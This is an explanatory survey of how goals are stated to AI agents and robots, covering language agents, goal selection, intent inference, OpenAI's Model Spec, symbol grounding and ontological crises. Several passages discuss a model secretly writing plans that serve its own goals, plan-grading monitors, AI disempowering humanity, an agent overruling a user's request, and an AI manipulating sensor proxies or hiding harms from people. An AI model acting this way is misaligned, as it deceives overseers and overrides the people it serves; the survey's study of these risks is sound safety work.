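They add that people can read the agent's goals and plans, so a person or another AI system can stop a dangerous one. For this reason, they think networks that act without stating a plan in words are much less safe. A VLA that goes straight from instruction to movement has this weakness. π0.5 and Hi Robot are easier to monitor because they write down each subtask, although "pick up the plate" doesn't explain why the arm moves as it does. The version of π0.5 that skipped this step came second in the tests, so developers who care only about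 performance may not have a strong reason to keep the step.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much language agents would reduce the risk of humanity losing control of advanced AI. They start from four probabilities by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, each conditional on the ones before:

- it is much harder to build safe systems than similar systems that seek power (0.4);
- some systems encounter inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65);
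- this goes as far as permanently disempowering humanity (0.4);
- disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

The product of the three values is about 10%. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second lowers it to about 0.05%, while cutting the three by 50%, 50% and 25% lowers it to about 1.9%. These reductions illustrate how strong the authors think their argument is, so the results are only as reliable as that judgement.

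### Choosing a goal the system already understands

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, includes this idea in a broader group of approaches he calls "goals selected from learned knowledge". Training by reward tries to create the right goal by responding to many examples of behaviour. Herd would first let the system learn about the world, by any method, and would then choose one of the concepts it has learned as its goal. He compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. Someone could show it many kind acts and hope it draws the right conclusion, but it would be more reliable to use the word "kindness", if the alien knows some English, or to read its mind and signal when it is thinking of the right thing.

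One way to make the choice is to give a language agent its goal in a sentence. Herd also builds on two proposals that would change the system's internals.

Steve Byrnes's plan is for a future AI that learns in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. One part produces thoughts, and another gives each thought a value that determines how attractive it is. Byrnes would let the AI learn until it understood a concept such as human flourishing, find the internal activity that represents the concept, and set its value very high. Plans that involve human flourishing would then appeal to the AI, much as a person who suddenly fell in love with the moon might stare at it, collect pictures of it and oppose anyone who wanted to destroy it. In *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, Herd considers this one of the two most practical plans he has found (a "tax" is the performance lost or extra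 effort needed to make an AI safe). But Byrnes called the plan "mediocre" when he published it, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he still lists it as one of two "sketchy" ideas for solving the alignment problem.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". He assumes that the AI's concepts resemble human ones, and that the AI contains a general search process that can look for ways to achieve any goal it is given. Researchers would find the search process and the concept they want, then make that concept the search's goal. Several commenters doubted that a trained system would contain such a process. A chess program, for instance, combines search with a great deal of knowledge about winning, and most of that knowledge would be useless if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that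 people switch their own problem-solving between tasks all the time, and that an AI needs a similar ability to solve the smaller problems within a large one. If he is right, the search can be redirected, but researchers still have to choose a good goal.

### Does the sentence pick out the right concept?

Leaving the goal in words can make a language agent safe only if the model has a good enough concept of what the goal describes, the words refer to that concept, and the agent's behaviour follows from them.

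Some goals require a better concept than others. Herd thinks current language models adequately understand a goal such as making sure a particular team can shut them down for adjustments. But he wouldn't trust them with "human flourishing" in every situation, and he concedes that a language agent will pursue its goals as it understands or misunderstands them. Byrnes has a related worry that as an AI learns more, it may encounter situations where the loose associations that make up a concept like human flourishing no longer go together. An AI that valued human flourishing might, for example, try to stop people from altering themselves so much that they no longer fitted its idea of a human.

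Ordinary goals involve concepts that are easier for the model, but the agent still has to apply them to its surroundings. Hi Robot had to recognise that reusable plastic cups count as dishes and paper cups as trash. GPT-4o could certainly have explained the difference, yet it mislabelled objects on a real table. Doing well in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply a concept to what it sees through a camera.

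A good concept doesn't help if the words or the internal edit select a different one. Suppose researchers look for the concept of human flourishing by recording which parts of the network become active when someone in a video says the phrase. They may instead find the concept of a person saying "human flourishing". This is a version of the pointers problem, the difficulty of making an AI's goal refer to what people care about in the world. Byrnes would study the candidate concept further before relying on it, but he doesn't claim to have a complete solution.

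Stating the goal in a sentence avoids the search through the network, but the sentence can still be ambiguous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an agent that learned to find yellow diagonal lines and, when it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, usually chose the gem. They point out that one can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters. That works if someone thinks of the distinction beforehand. Otherwise the model may pick the wrong one, although it will probably choose better than the agent trained on yellow lines because it encodes a lot of information about what people usually want.

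### Does the sentence control what the agent does?

One of Herd's readers objected that training on human feedback may also select a goal from learned knowledge. In such training, a model learns to give answers like the ones people rated highly. On one view, this mostly brings out behaviour the model had already learned from text. Herd agreed that feedback selects goals, but said they are poorly specified, such as doing things that people like in the situations they rated.

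An example from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini supports his reply. InstructGPT, an early model trained on feedback, was supposed to learn to give helpful answers to harmless questions. It also explained how to steal without getting caught, as if it had learned to be helpful whether or not the answer did harm. This is a difficulty for language agents too, because the model inside the agent has usually been through such training before anyone writes the goal sentence, and may have tendencies that the sentence doesn't mention.

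Byrnes's plan deals with this more directly than a language agent does, because it changes how much the AI values the goal. Herd makes a similar distinction about children. A parent can tell a child that hitting is wrong but can't set how much the child cares, so Herd calls this "goal suggestion". A goal written in a text file is also closer to a suggestion, and the model's training determines how reliably the model follows it.

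Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether an advanced model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They think this would be difficult because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by storing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose having another model grade each plan and block the dangerous ones.

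The first of these points is now weak, because Shi and colleagues trained their upper model specifically to write commands for a robot, and a model that plans for an agent will usually need information about what the agent can do. The point about memory is stronger, but it applies only to schemes that need notes. A constant tendency, such as π0's tendency to clear the whole table, comes from the weights and has the same effect at every step without leaving anything in the files.

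### An agent's behaviour, map and plans

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in an agent's behaviour and internal representations that it was pursuing its stated goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as heading for one corner.

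They also tested the model with a locked door blocking the way, and it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts but picked up the key in 17%. Fewer than 3% of its moves were mistakes, and three quarters of those took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of attempts, while an agent with no preference would collect it in about half. Its success rate was slightly lower with the key than without it (71.4% against 75.5%), but over about 100 pairs of attempts that difference could easily be chance.

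Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to ignore surplus keys in a situation close to this one. They were mostly right, since the model left the key alone in 83% of attempts and almost always reached the goal. The exceptions matter because the instructions gave the model no reason to pursue the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A person who read the goal before each attempt could not have told which attempts would include a detour, because the goal was the same every time.

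They trained probes, small classifiers that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the model's map of the grid just before the model began to reason. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Errors in the map could explain some apparent failures, because on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map.

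82.5% of the model's moves were best according to the decoded map, compared with about 87% according to the real grid. If the probe had recovered exactly what the model was acting on, the first figure should have been higher. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but having more candidates also makes it easier for a move to match one.

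Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from after. It was better at predicting the first five moves together from the earlier activity, though it got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. The model seems to start with a rough map of the grid and a vague route, then focus on the next move.

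These results show that the model holds information about the goal and that its moves are largely consistent with it, but they don't establish that this information causes the moves. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. A more direct test of whether the stated goal determines the moves would keep the grid the same, change only the goal, for example from reaching the goal square to collecting the key, and check whether the decoded plan and the moves change with it.

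## Treating the words as evidence of what the person wants

The sentence fixes the goal whether it becomes a condition, a program, a question for a judge or a direct instruction. Some researchers argue that the agent should always treat the words as evidence of what the person wants, rather than as the goal itself. The agent would combine them with other evidence and stay uncertain as long as the evidence is inconclusive.

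The main argument for treating words as evidence of what a person wants is that people leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who says "Can you hold that door?" The sentence doesn't specify whether they mean the door they have just passed or the one they are walking towards, but anyone watching can tell. A literal reading ignores this context, which the speaker was relying on.

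People also phrase instructions with particular situations in mind. "Wash dishes with dishwasher" works well for plates and cups. If the counter also holds a wooden bowl that the hot water would crack, the instruction seems to cover the bowl only because the speaker wasn't thinking about it.

Staying uncertain also lets the agent learn from objections. An agent that gives one reading a probability of 0.9 can treat "no, not that one" as new evidence, but if it gives that reading a probability of 1, nothing the person says or does next can change its estimate of the goal.

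### Bayes' rule and two cups

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. For a possible goal g, an utterance u, observed actions a and a scene s,

P(g | u, a, s) ∝ P(g | s) × P(u | g, s) × P(a | g, s).

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person speaks or moves. The second is the probability that someone with that goal would say these words in this scene, and the third is the probability that they would act this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent computes the product for every goal and divides each product by their total. This version assumes that, for any given goal, the words and the actions are independent.

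Suppose a person says "get me the cup" and there are two cups on the table, one clean and one dirty. They may want the clean one to drink from or the dirty one to wash. The agent starts at 0.8 for the clean cup. Someone who wanted the clean cup might call it just "the cup" half the time, whereas someone who wanted the dirty one would usually mention the dirt and say "the cup" only a quarter of the time. The products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the probability of the clean cup rises to 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. The agent then watches the person and updates again:

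| Evidence | Its probability if they want the clean cup | Its probability if they want the dirty cup | Clean cup, after | Dirty cup, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Get me the cup" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| A glance at the dirty cup | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Picking up a sponge at the sink | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The glance is weak evidence because people look at things for many reasons. The sponge is strong enough evidence to reverse the agent's best guess, even though the instruction hasn't changed.

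The agent also has to decide whether to act or ask. Suppose bringing the wrong cup wastes 20 seconds and asking takes 3. Given the words alone, bringing the clean cup wastes an expected 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 seconds, so the agent should bring it. After the glance the expected waste is 4 seconds, and after the sponge it is 5 seconds even for the better guess, so in both cases the agent should ask. If it can carry both cups, it may not need to guess or ask.

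### Combining a planner with a language model

The probabilities in the table are invented. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system, CLIPS, that computes them. For each possible goal, it does the following:

1. A planner works out how the person and the assistant could reach the goal together. The person is more likely to take actions that lead to cheaper plans, with a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). A larger β means that the person keeps more closely to the best plan.
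2. The system looks ahead along the plan, picks out important actions such as handing over a key, and combines a few of them into a command that the person might give.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person's actual words are as a way of phrasing that command.
4. The system multiplies this by the probability of the person's own movements under the plan.

The assistant doesn't treat its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still so far that the goal required no help. Once it has a probability for each goal, the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

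In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. In a puzzle with coloured gems behind locked doors, a player asked for a red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetched both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household problems. They also showed the puzzles to 100 people, who each judged 15 of them. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the person's true goal.

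| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

A blind guess among the four gems would score 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little, but they helped a great deal once the system combined them with the words. No method could score 1, because some puzzles don't contain enough information to determine the goal. CLIPS also closely matched people's average judgements, with correlations of 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help.

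GPT-4V is an old model, and it saw only the last frame of an animation that people watched in full, so its score is weak evidence about current models. CLIPS also helped its partner reach the goal 1.26 to 1.68 times faster than the alternatives did, but that partner was a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, and a real person may have no such plan.

People also make mistakes when they speak. In *Generative Semantic Transformation Process*, Martinsons, Muchovej and Yildirim (2024) built a model that infers a goal from a garbled description of someone's movements. A simulated character walks across a grid to one of four squares. A planner works out the route to each square, and a program turns the route into phrases such as "went 3 left". With a probability of 0.2, the program replaces a word with one that GPT-2, a small early language model, predicts from the preceding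 text. The observer never sees the character move. It reads the phrases one at a time and updates the probability that each square is the goal.

One sentence was "went opened down, walked immediately follows, jumped two went, went 2 west". The only directions left in it are down and west. Knowing the four squares the character could be going to makes up for the missing words, because only one of them is both below and to the left of the start.

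Sixteen people read 13 such sentences and chose a square after each phrase. By the end of every sentence, both the model and the people had found the right square. The model's probabilities accounted for 69% of the variation in people's answers across all the phrases, while GPT-3.5's accounted for none. However, Martinsons and colleagues used the model to generate the sentences, so it already had a correct account of how the errors arose, which nobody can give an agent for the people it will meet.

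### A reward function as evidence

The same reasoning applies when a person writes the goal as code. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps with grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

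They propose treating the written reward as a statement about which behaviour is good in the situations Alice had in mind. Each route has features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the routes that w̃ produces on her original maps. Then

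P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The exponential is large when w assigns those routes high reward. Z(w) adds up the same quantity over every reward function that Alice could have written, so a candidate does not become more likely just by assigning high reward to all routes. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions.

None of the original maps contain lava, so the lava feature is zero for every route, and the weight on lava has no effect on the fraction. The robot is therefore exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before Alice wrote anything, and her silence about lava doesn't mean that she considers it harmless.

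The robot must still use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves 5 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −20, 0 and +20. The shortcut is worth +5 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is 5 − 20 = −15, so the robot goes around.

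In simulation, robots that reasoned this way avoided the lava when they could identify the terrain directly. When lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on another, though the two had always agreed before, the robots went to a square that registered as the target on both. The method still worked when the robots had only raw measurements and no label for lava. It did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier labeled lava as one of those three before the robots could reason about it.

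A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't mention will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Collecting more evidence of what the designer wants can reduce the robot's uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and combines them as separate observations. The robot can also ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to be key.

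### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which bases this rule on conformal prediction, a calibration method that guarantees an error rate. In one example, the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

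A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. These scores aren't reliable on their own, because the model may give a high probability to a wrong option.

To calibrate them, the researchers collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. For every scenario they computed

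κ = 1 − (the score of the correct option),

which is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Suppose the user will accept an error rate ε of 15%. The researchers sort the 400 values of κ from low to high and take the one at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. Call it q. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, for example, the cut-off is 0.3. With scores of 0.52 for the plastic bowl and 0.38 for the metal one, both options remain, so the robot asks. With scores of 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot goes ahead.

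If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the combined order. The probability that it is no higher than q is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in that case the correct option is in the set. If the set contains several options, the person picks the right one, so the robot can fail only when the correct option is missing, which happens at most 15% of the time.

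This holds however poor the model's scores are, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the agent asks more often. The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets Ren and colleagues might have collected, so they used a slightly stricter cut-off that achieves the target with 99% probability for the set they had. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the correct step with the lowest score in each sequence.

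In 2023, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. A stronger model should need even less help, because it will more often assign nearly all the probability to one correct option.

The guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly and that new scenarios resemble the calibration ones, so 400 scenarios from one kitchen may not be a good guide to another. It also covers only the choice of step, so the robot may still drop the bowl. The 15% is an average over all scenarios that counts every error equally, so a robot could meet the target while making most of its mistakes with metal bowls.

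### What the agent assumes about the person

The main objection to inferring goals is that the agent needs a model of the person, and the model may be wrong. Even one wrong estimate of a habit can change the agent's best guess. In the cup example, suppose this person often picks up the sponge to wipe the table, so the probability of picking it up when they want the clean cup is 0.30, not 0.05. The probability that they want the dirty cup, given that they picked up the sponge, then falls from 0.75 to 0.33, and the agent's best guess is the clean cup again.

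Errors of this kind occurred even in the simple grid experiment. Martinsons and colleagues' model started with equal probabilities for the four squares, but people chose one of them more often than the model did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume designers make random errors, when real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

The problem is worse if the true goal isn't among the candidates, because its prior is then zero and no evidence can raise it. CLIPS lists every possible goal in advance, which is feasible for four gems but not for everything a person might want in a kitchen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidate rewards, as long as the agent has a prior over them and can approximately update it, but someone still has to choose the set. KnowNo's option E partly helps by letting the person name a step the model missed. It doesn't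 help when the robot settles on a single wrong option without asking, or when the agent fails to notice that an instruction is impossible.

Defenders can reply that a literal agent has a model of the person too. It assumes that people say exactly what they mean and foresee every situation, which is a worse model than CLIPS's. An agent with a rough model can also allow for the model's errors by lowering β, so that each piece of evidence counts for less.

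Another objection is that questions take time, and people may stop answering them carefully if there are too many. The agent should therefore ask only when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the burden of asking. In the cup example, it should ask once the chance of error exceeds 3/20, or 15%. If a mistake could start a fire and be 1,000 times as bad as asking, it should ask once the chance exceeds 0.1%. KnowNo uses the same cut-off whatever is at stake. CLIPS does weigh the stakes but can't ask questions, though it can choose an action that helps with several possible goals. When a player asked for "a red door" and there were two, it unlocked the one that led to both of the likely gems.

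The hardest objection to answer with better statistics is that the agent may infer a goal the person did not ask it to pursue. Suppose a person asks for a third glass of wine, and the agent predicts that they will regret it and brings water. Even if the prediction is correct, the agent has overruled the request, and an agent that acts on its own conclusions about what people want can do this whenever it is confident enough.

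### OpenAI's compromise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The first of the Spec's five values is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and an instruction is usually the clearest signal of what they value.

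OpenAI's updated Model Spec treats instructions as especially strong evidence of what a person wants. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that this context must not override the details of a request. If an instruction is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings where it can and ask when it needs to.

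The Spec rejects purely literal obedience, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user may later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. By this standard, an agent asked for a third glass of wine can mention that it is the third, but should then bring it.

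*Our approach to the model spec* gives a further reason for restraint. If OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would settle moral questions for very many people. It therefore has them follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

The compromise is a statement of intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz approves of the discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request. But he complains that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples give a model little help with the hard cases, where what a person asked for differs from what they seem to want.

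## Whether the words refer to things in the agent's world

An agent has to connect the word "plate" with the plates in front of it, whether it follows a request literally or according to its intent. A planner doesn't make this connection. If someone replaced "plate" with "g17" throughout its files, it would find the same plan, because its rules depend only on which symbols match. People make the connection when they read the goal, and some other part of the robot has to make it before the arm moves.

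Every use of a goal in words relies on a connection between the words and things in the agent's world. A logical condition needs a way to determine whether (on plate dishwasher) is true of this kitchen, and a program needs a value for state.plate. When a vision-language model judges the result or a vision-language-action model acts on the sentence directly, a trained network links words to images, and it may have learned the wrong link. An agent that treats words as evidence of the speaker's goal describes the possible goals in terms of its own model of the kitchen, which may differ from the speaker's.

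### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. An adult might eventually manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they already have a language and know what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language could never start. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

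That footnote now applies to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls such a model a "super-dictionary" that can extend a definition until it resolves every confusion. This is useful to people whose words are already grounded, but he considers the model completely ungrounded.

His solution doesn't require a direct connection for every word. According to *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009), about 10% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. For the basic words, Harnad proposes two kinds of representation:

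- An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern that an object produces on the senses. It lets the system tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
- A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things that could be confused with them, such as donkeys. It lets the system name a horse when it sees one.

Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in perception, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could use that definition to recognise one. A kitchen robot might learn "clean" and "dry" from examples, and "ready to put away" from a definition that combines them.

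Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the distinguishing features of things from sensory patterns paired with their names. CLIP learned from captioned images in a similar way, so by his 1990 standard the words of a vision-language model are more plausibly grounded than those of a model trained only on text. His behavioural test is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

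### Roy's cup

Deb Roy, who built robots that responded to speech, argues in *Semiotic Schemas* (2005) that recognising things is not enough for grounding. If perception only produces a picture or a label inside the robot, something else still has to interpret it. Roy therefore sets two conditions for a grounded belief that a cup is on the table. The cup must have caused the belief, for example through light or touch, and the belief must let the agent predict how its actions would affect the cup.

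He represents such a belief as a schema, a network of possible actions and their expected results. The schema for a cup at location L works roughly like this:

1. If the robot looks at L, it should find a region with the shape of a cup.
2. If it reaches to L, its hand should touch something.
3. If it closes its gripper there, it should feel a stable grip.
4. If it then moves its hand, the cup should move too.

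When a prediction fails, the robot has reason to lower its confidence that there is a cup. Vision and touch share the same location L, so when the robot finds the cup by one sense, it can direct the other to the same place. A photograph of a cup has a different schema, in which looking succeeds and touching fails. Roy's robot Ripley, an arm with cameras and touch sensors in its gripper, could connect "soft" and "hard" with the resistance it measured when it squeezed an object.

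This explains what was missing with the cabinet door that looks closed but hasn't latched. A camera can cause the belief CLOSED, but the robot should also predict from that belief that the door will stay put when pulled gently. If the robot tests the prediction, it will discover the mistake.

Roy's account has gaps. People designed most of the structure of his schemas by hand, and the schema for a cup leaves out that cups hold drinks.

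### Can text alone supply the connection?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Training on form alone gives the system only one side of this relation, so it lacks the connection that makes the words meaningful.

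The main question is whether text is only form. Rhee describes a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen, who point out that people have a history of using the words in a training set to refer to things. People can talk about Napoleon or electrons without having perceived them, because other people have passed on the words. A language model's words might refer to things in the same way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from using one word for five different things:

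| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | An internal state that is about plates |
| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and sensing or movement | "Plate" and how a plate looks and feels |
| Relational | Words and other words | "Plate", "bowl" and "dish" |
| Communicative | The understanding of two speakers | Agreeing which plate they mean |
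| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | "Plate" and the fact that most plates can go in a dishwasher |

They regard referential grounding as the core of the problem. It requires an internal state to carry information about the thing it refers to, and to have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. A fuel gauge meets both requirements, because the needle moves with the fuel level and the manufacturer installed it for that reason. A damp patch on a ceiling may vary with the rain just as reliably, but it fails the second requirement because nobody put it there to indicate rain.

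Plates affect what people write about plates, and the writing affects a language model's training, so the model's internal states can carry information about plates even if it has never received an image. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models also meet the second requirement, particularly those trained on human feedback. In their view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to meet the requirements, and having one isn't enough, since a network trained on images can also fail to meet them. They don't claim that a grounded model understands anything.

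Their case seems most open to challenge on the second requirement. People can rate a false answer highly if it sounds right, so the function of the states that human feedback produces might be to win approval, which would only sometimes involve carrying accurate information.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that "plate" refers to plates in general, but a robot has to find the particular plate that the speaker wants put in the dishwasher. Roy gives the example of a customer who tells a waiter "This coffee is cold!" The waiter can't work out which cup to replace just from knowing what coffee is. An agent therefore needs sensorimotor and communicative grounding for practical reasons, even if it could refer to plates without them.

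Rhee accepts that language models may have a form of reference but rejects the idea that a word "hooks onto" an object, since nobody can inspect such a hook in another person. People judge whether a speaker is referring to Paris by whether the speaker can answer questions about it, distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and return to the topic later. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. On this account, such profiles leave traces in text, and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. The resulting reference is derivative, because it comes from human practice and lacks human perception and memory. Rhee cites research that found internal features corresponding to particular entities, but treats it as indirect evidence.

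A profile can also be incomplete, so it describes robots better than a yes-or-no answer about grounding. One robot might answer any question about plates but fail to see a glass one. Another might see the glass plate but lose track of which one it was after someone moved the stack.

### Goals about things in another model

John Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search assumed that the AI's concepts resemble human ones. In *The Pointers Problem*, he explains what goes wrong if they don't. People's goals mostly concern things they infer rather than observe directly, which statisticians call latent variables. Someone looking at a plate sees a shine and infers that it is clean. They want the plate to be clean, so one that only looks clean doesn't meet their goal, even if they never find out.

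An AI that learns from people's judgements can learn the wrong target. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to any world whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but don't notice mass killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want the killings kept out of the news.

This assumes that there is a fact the person's estimate could be wrong about. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and believing that they are happy would not be enough. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable the person cares about. An AI that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but the goal may be undefined in a more accurate model.

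Many concepts do correspond to something in the world. Wentworth's example is "tree". You can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise the pattern. He later pursued this idea in research on natural abstractions, which he discusses in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The same is probably true of plates and dishwashers. It is less likely to be true of "human flourishing", because people themselves may disagree about what it includes.

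A commenter who had raised the same problem earlier doubted that a general method for matching concepts would solve it. People have often found that something they valued wasn't real, and they have views about how to adjust. The commenter would rather the AI learn how people, on reflection, want such cases handled.

### A corridor with an extra square

The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent when it learns something new. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls an agent's model of what exists its ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer be well defined, which he calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects,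 it has to work out what the goal now means.

De Blanc works through an example of an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. If U(o) was the value of an old state, the value of a new state is

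U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o).

A program searches for φ and a translation in the other direction that make each model's predictions about movements and sensor readings match the other's after translation. The table shows the best result from ten runs, rounded, and its effect on two goals. The first goal is de Blanc's, and the second is a variation that shows the source of the problem.

| New square | Matching old square | New value if the goal was the right-hand end | New value if the goal was the third square |
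|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal still works because the agent's sensors identify the right-hand end in both models. The second goal now sends the agent to the fourth square, which is correct if the person wanted the agent one step from the right-hand wall, but wrong if they wanted it three squares from the left. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so the person had no reason to say which they meant, and the structure of the two models doesn't show which either.

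De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which would avoid the crisis because the sensors stay the same. He rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

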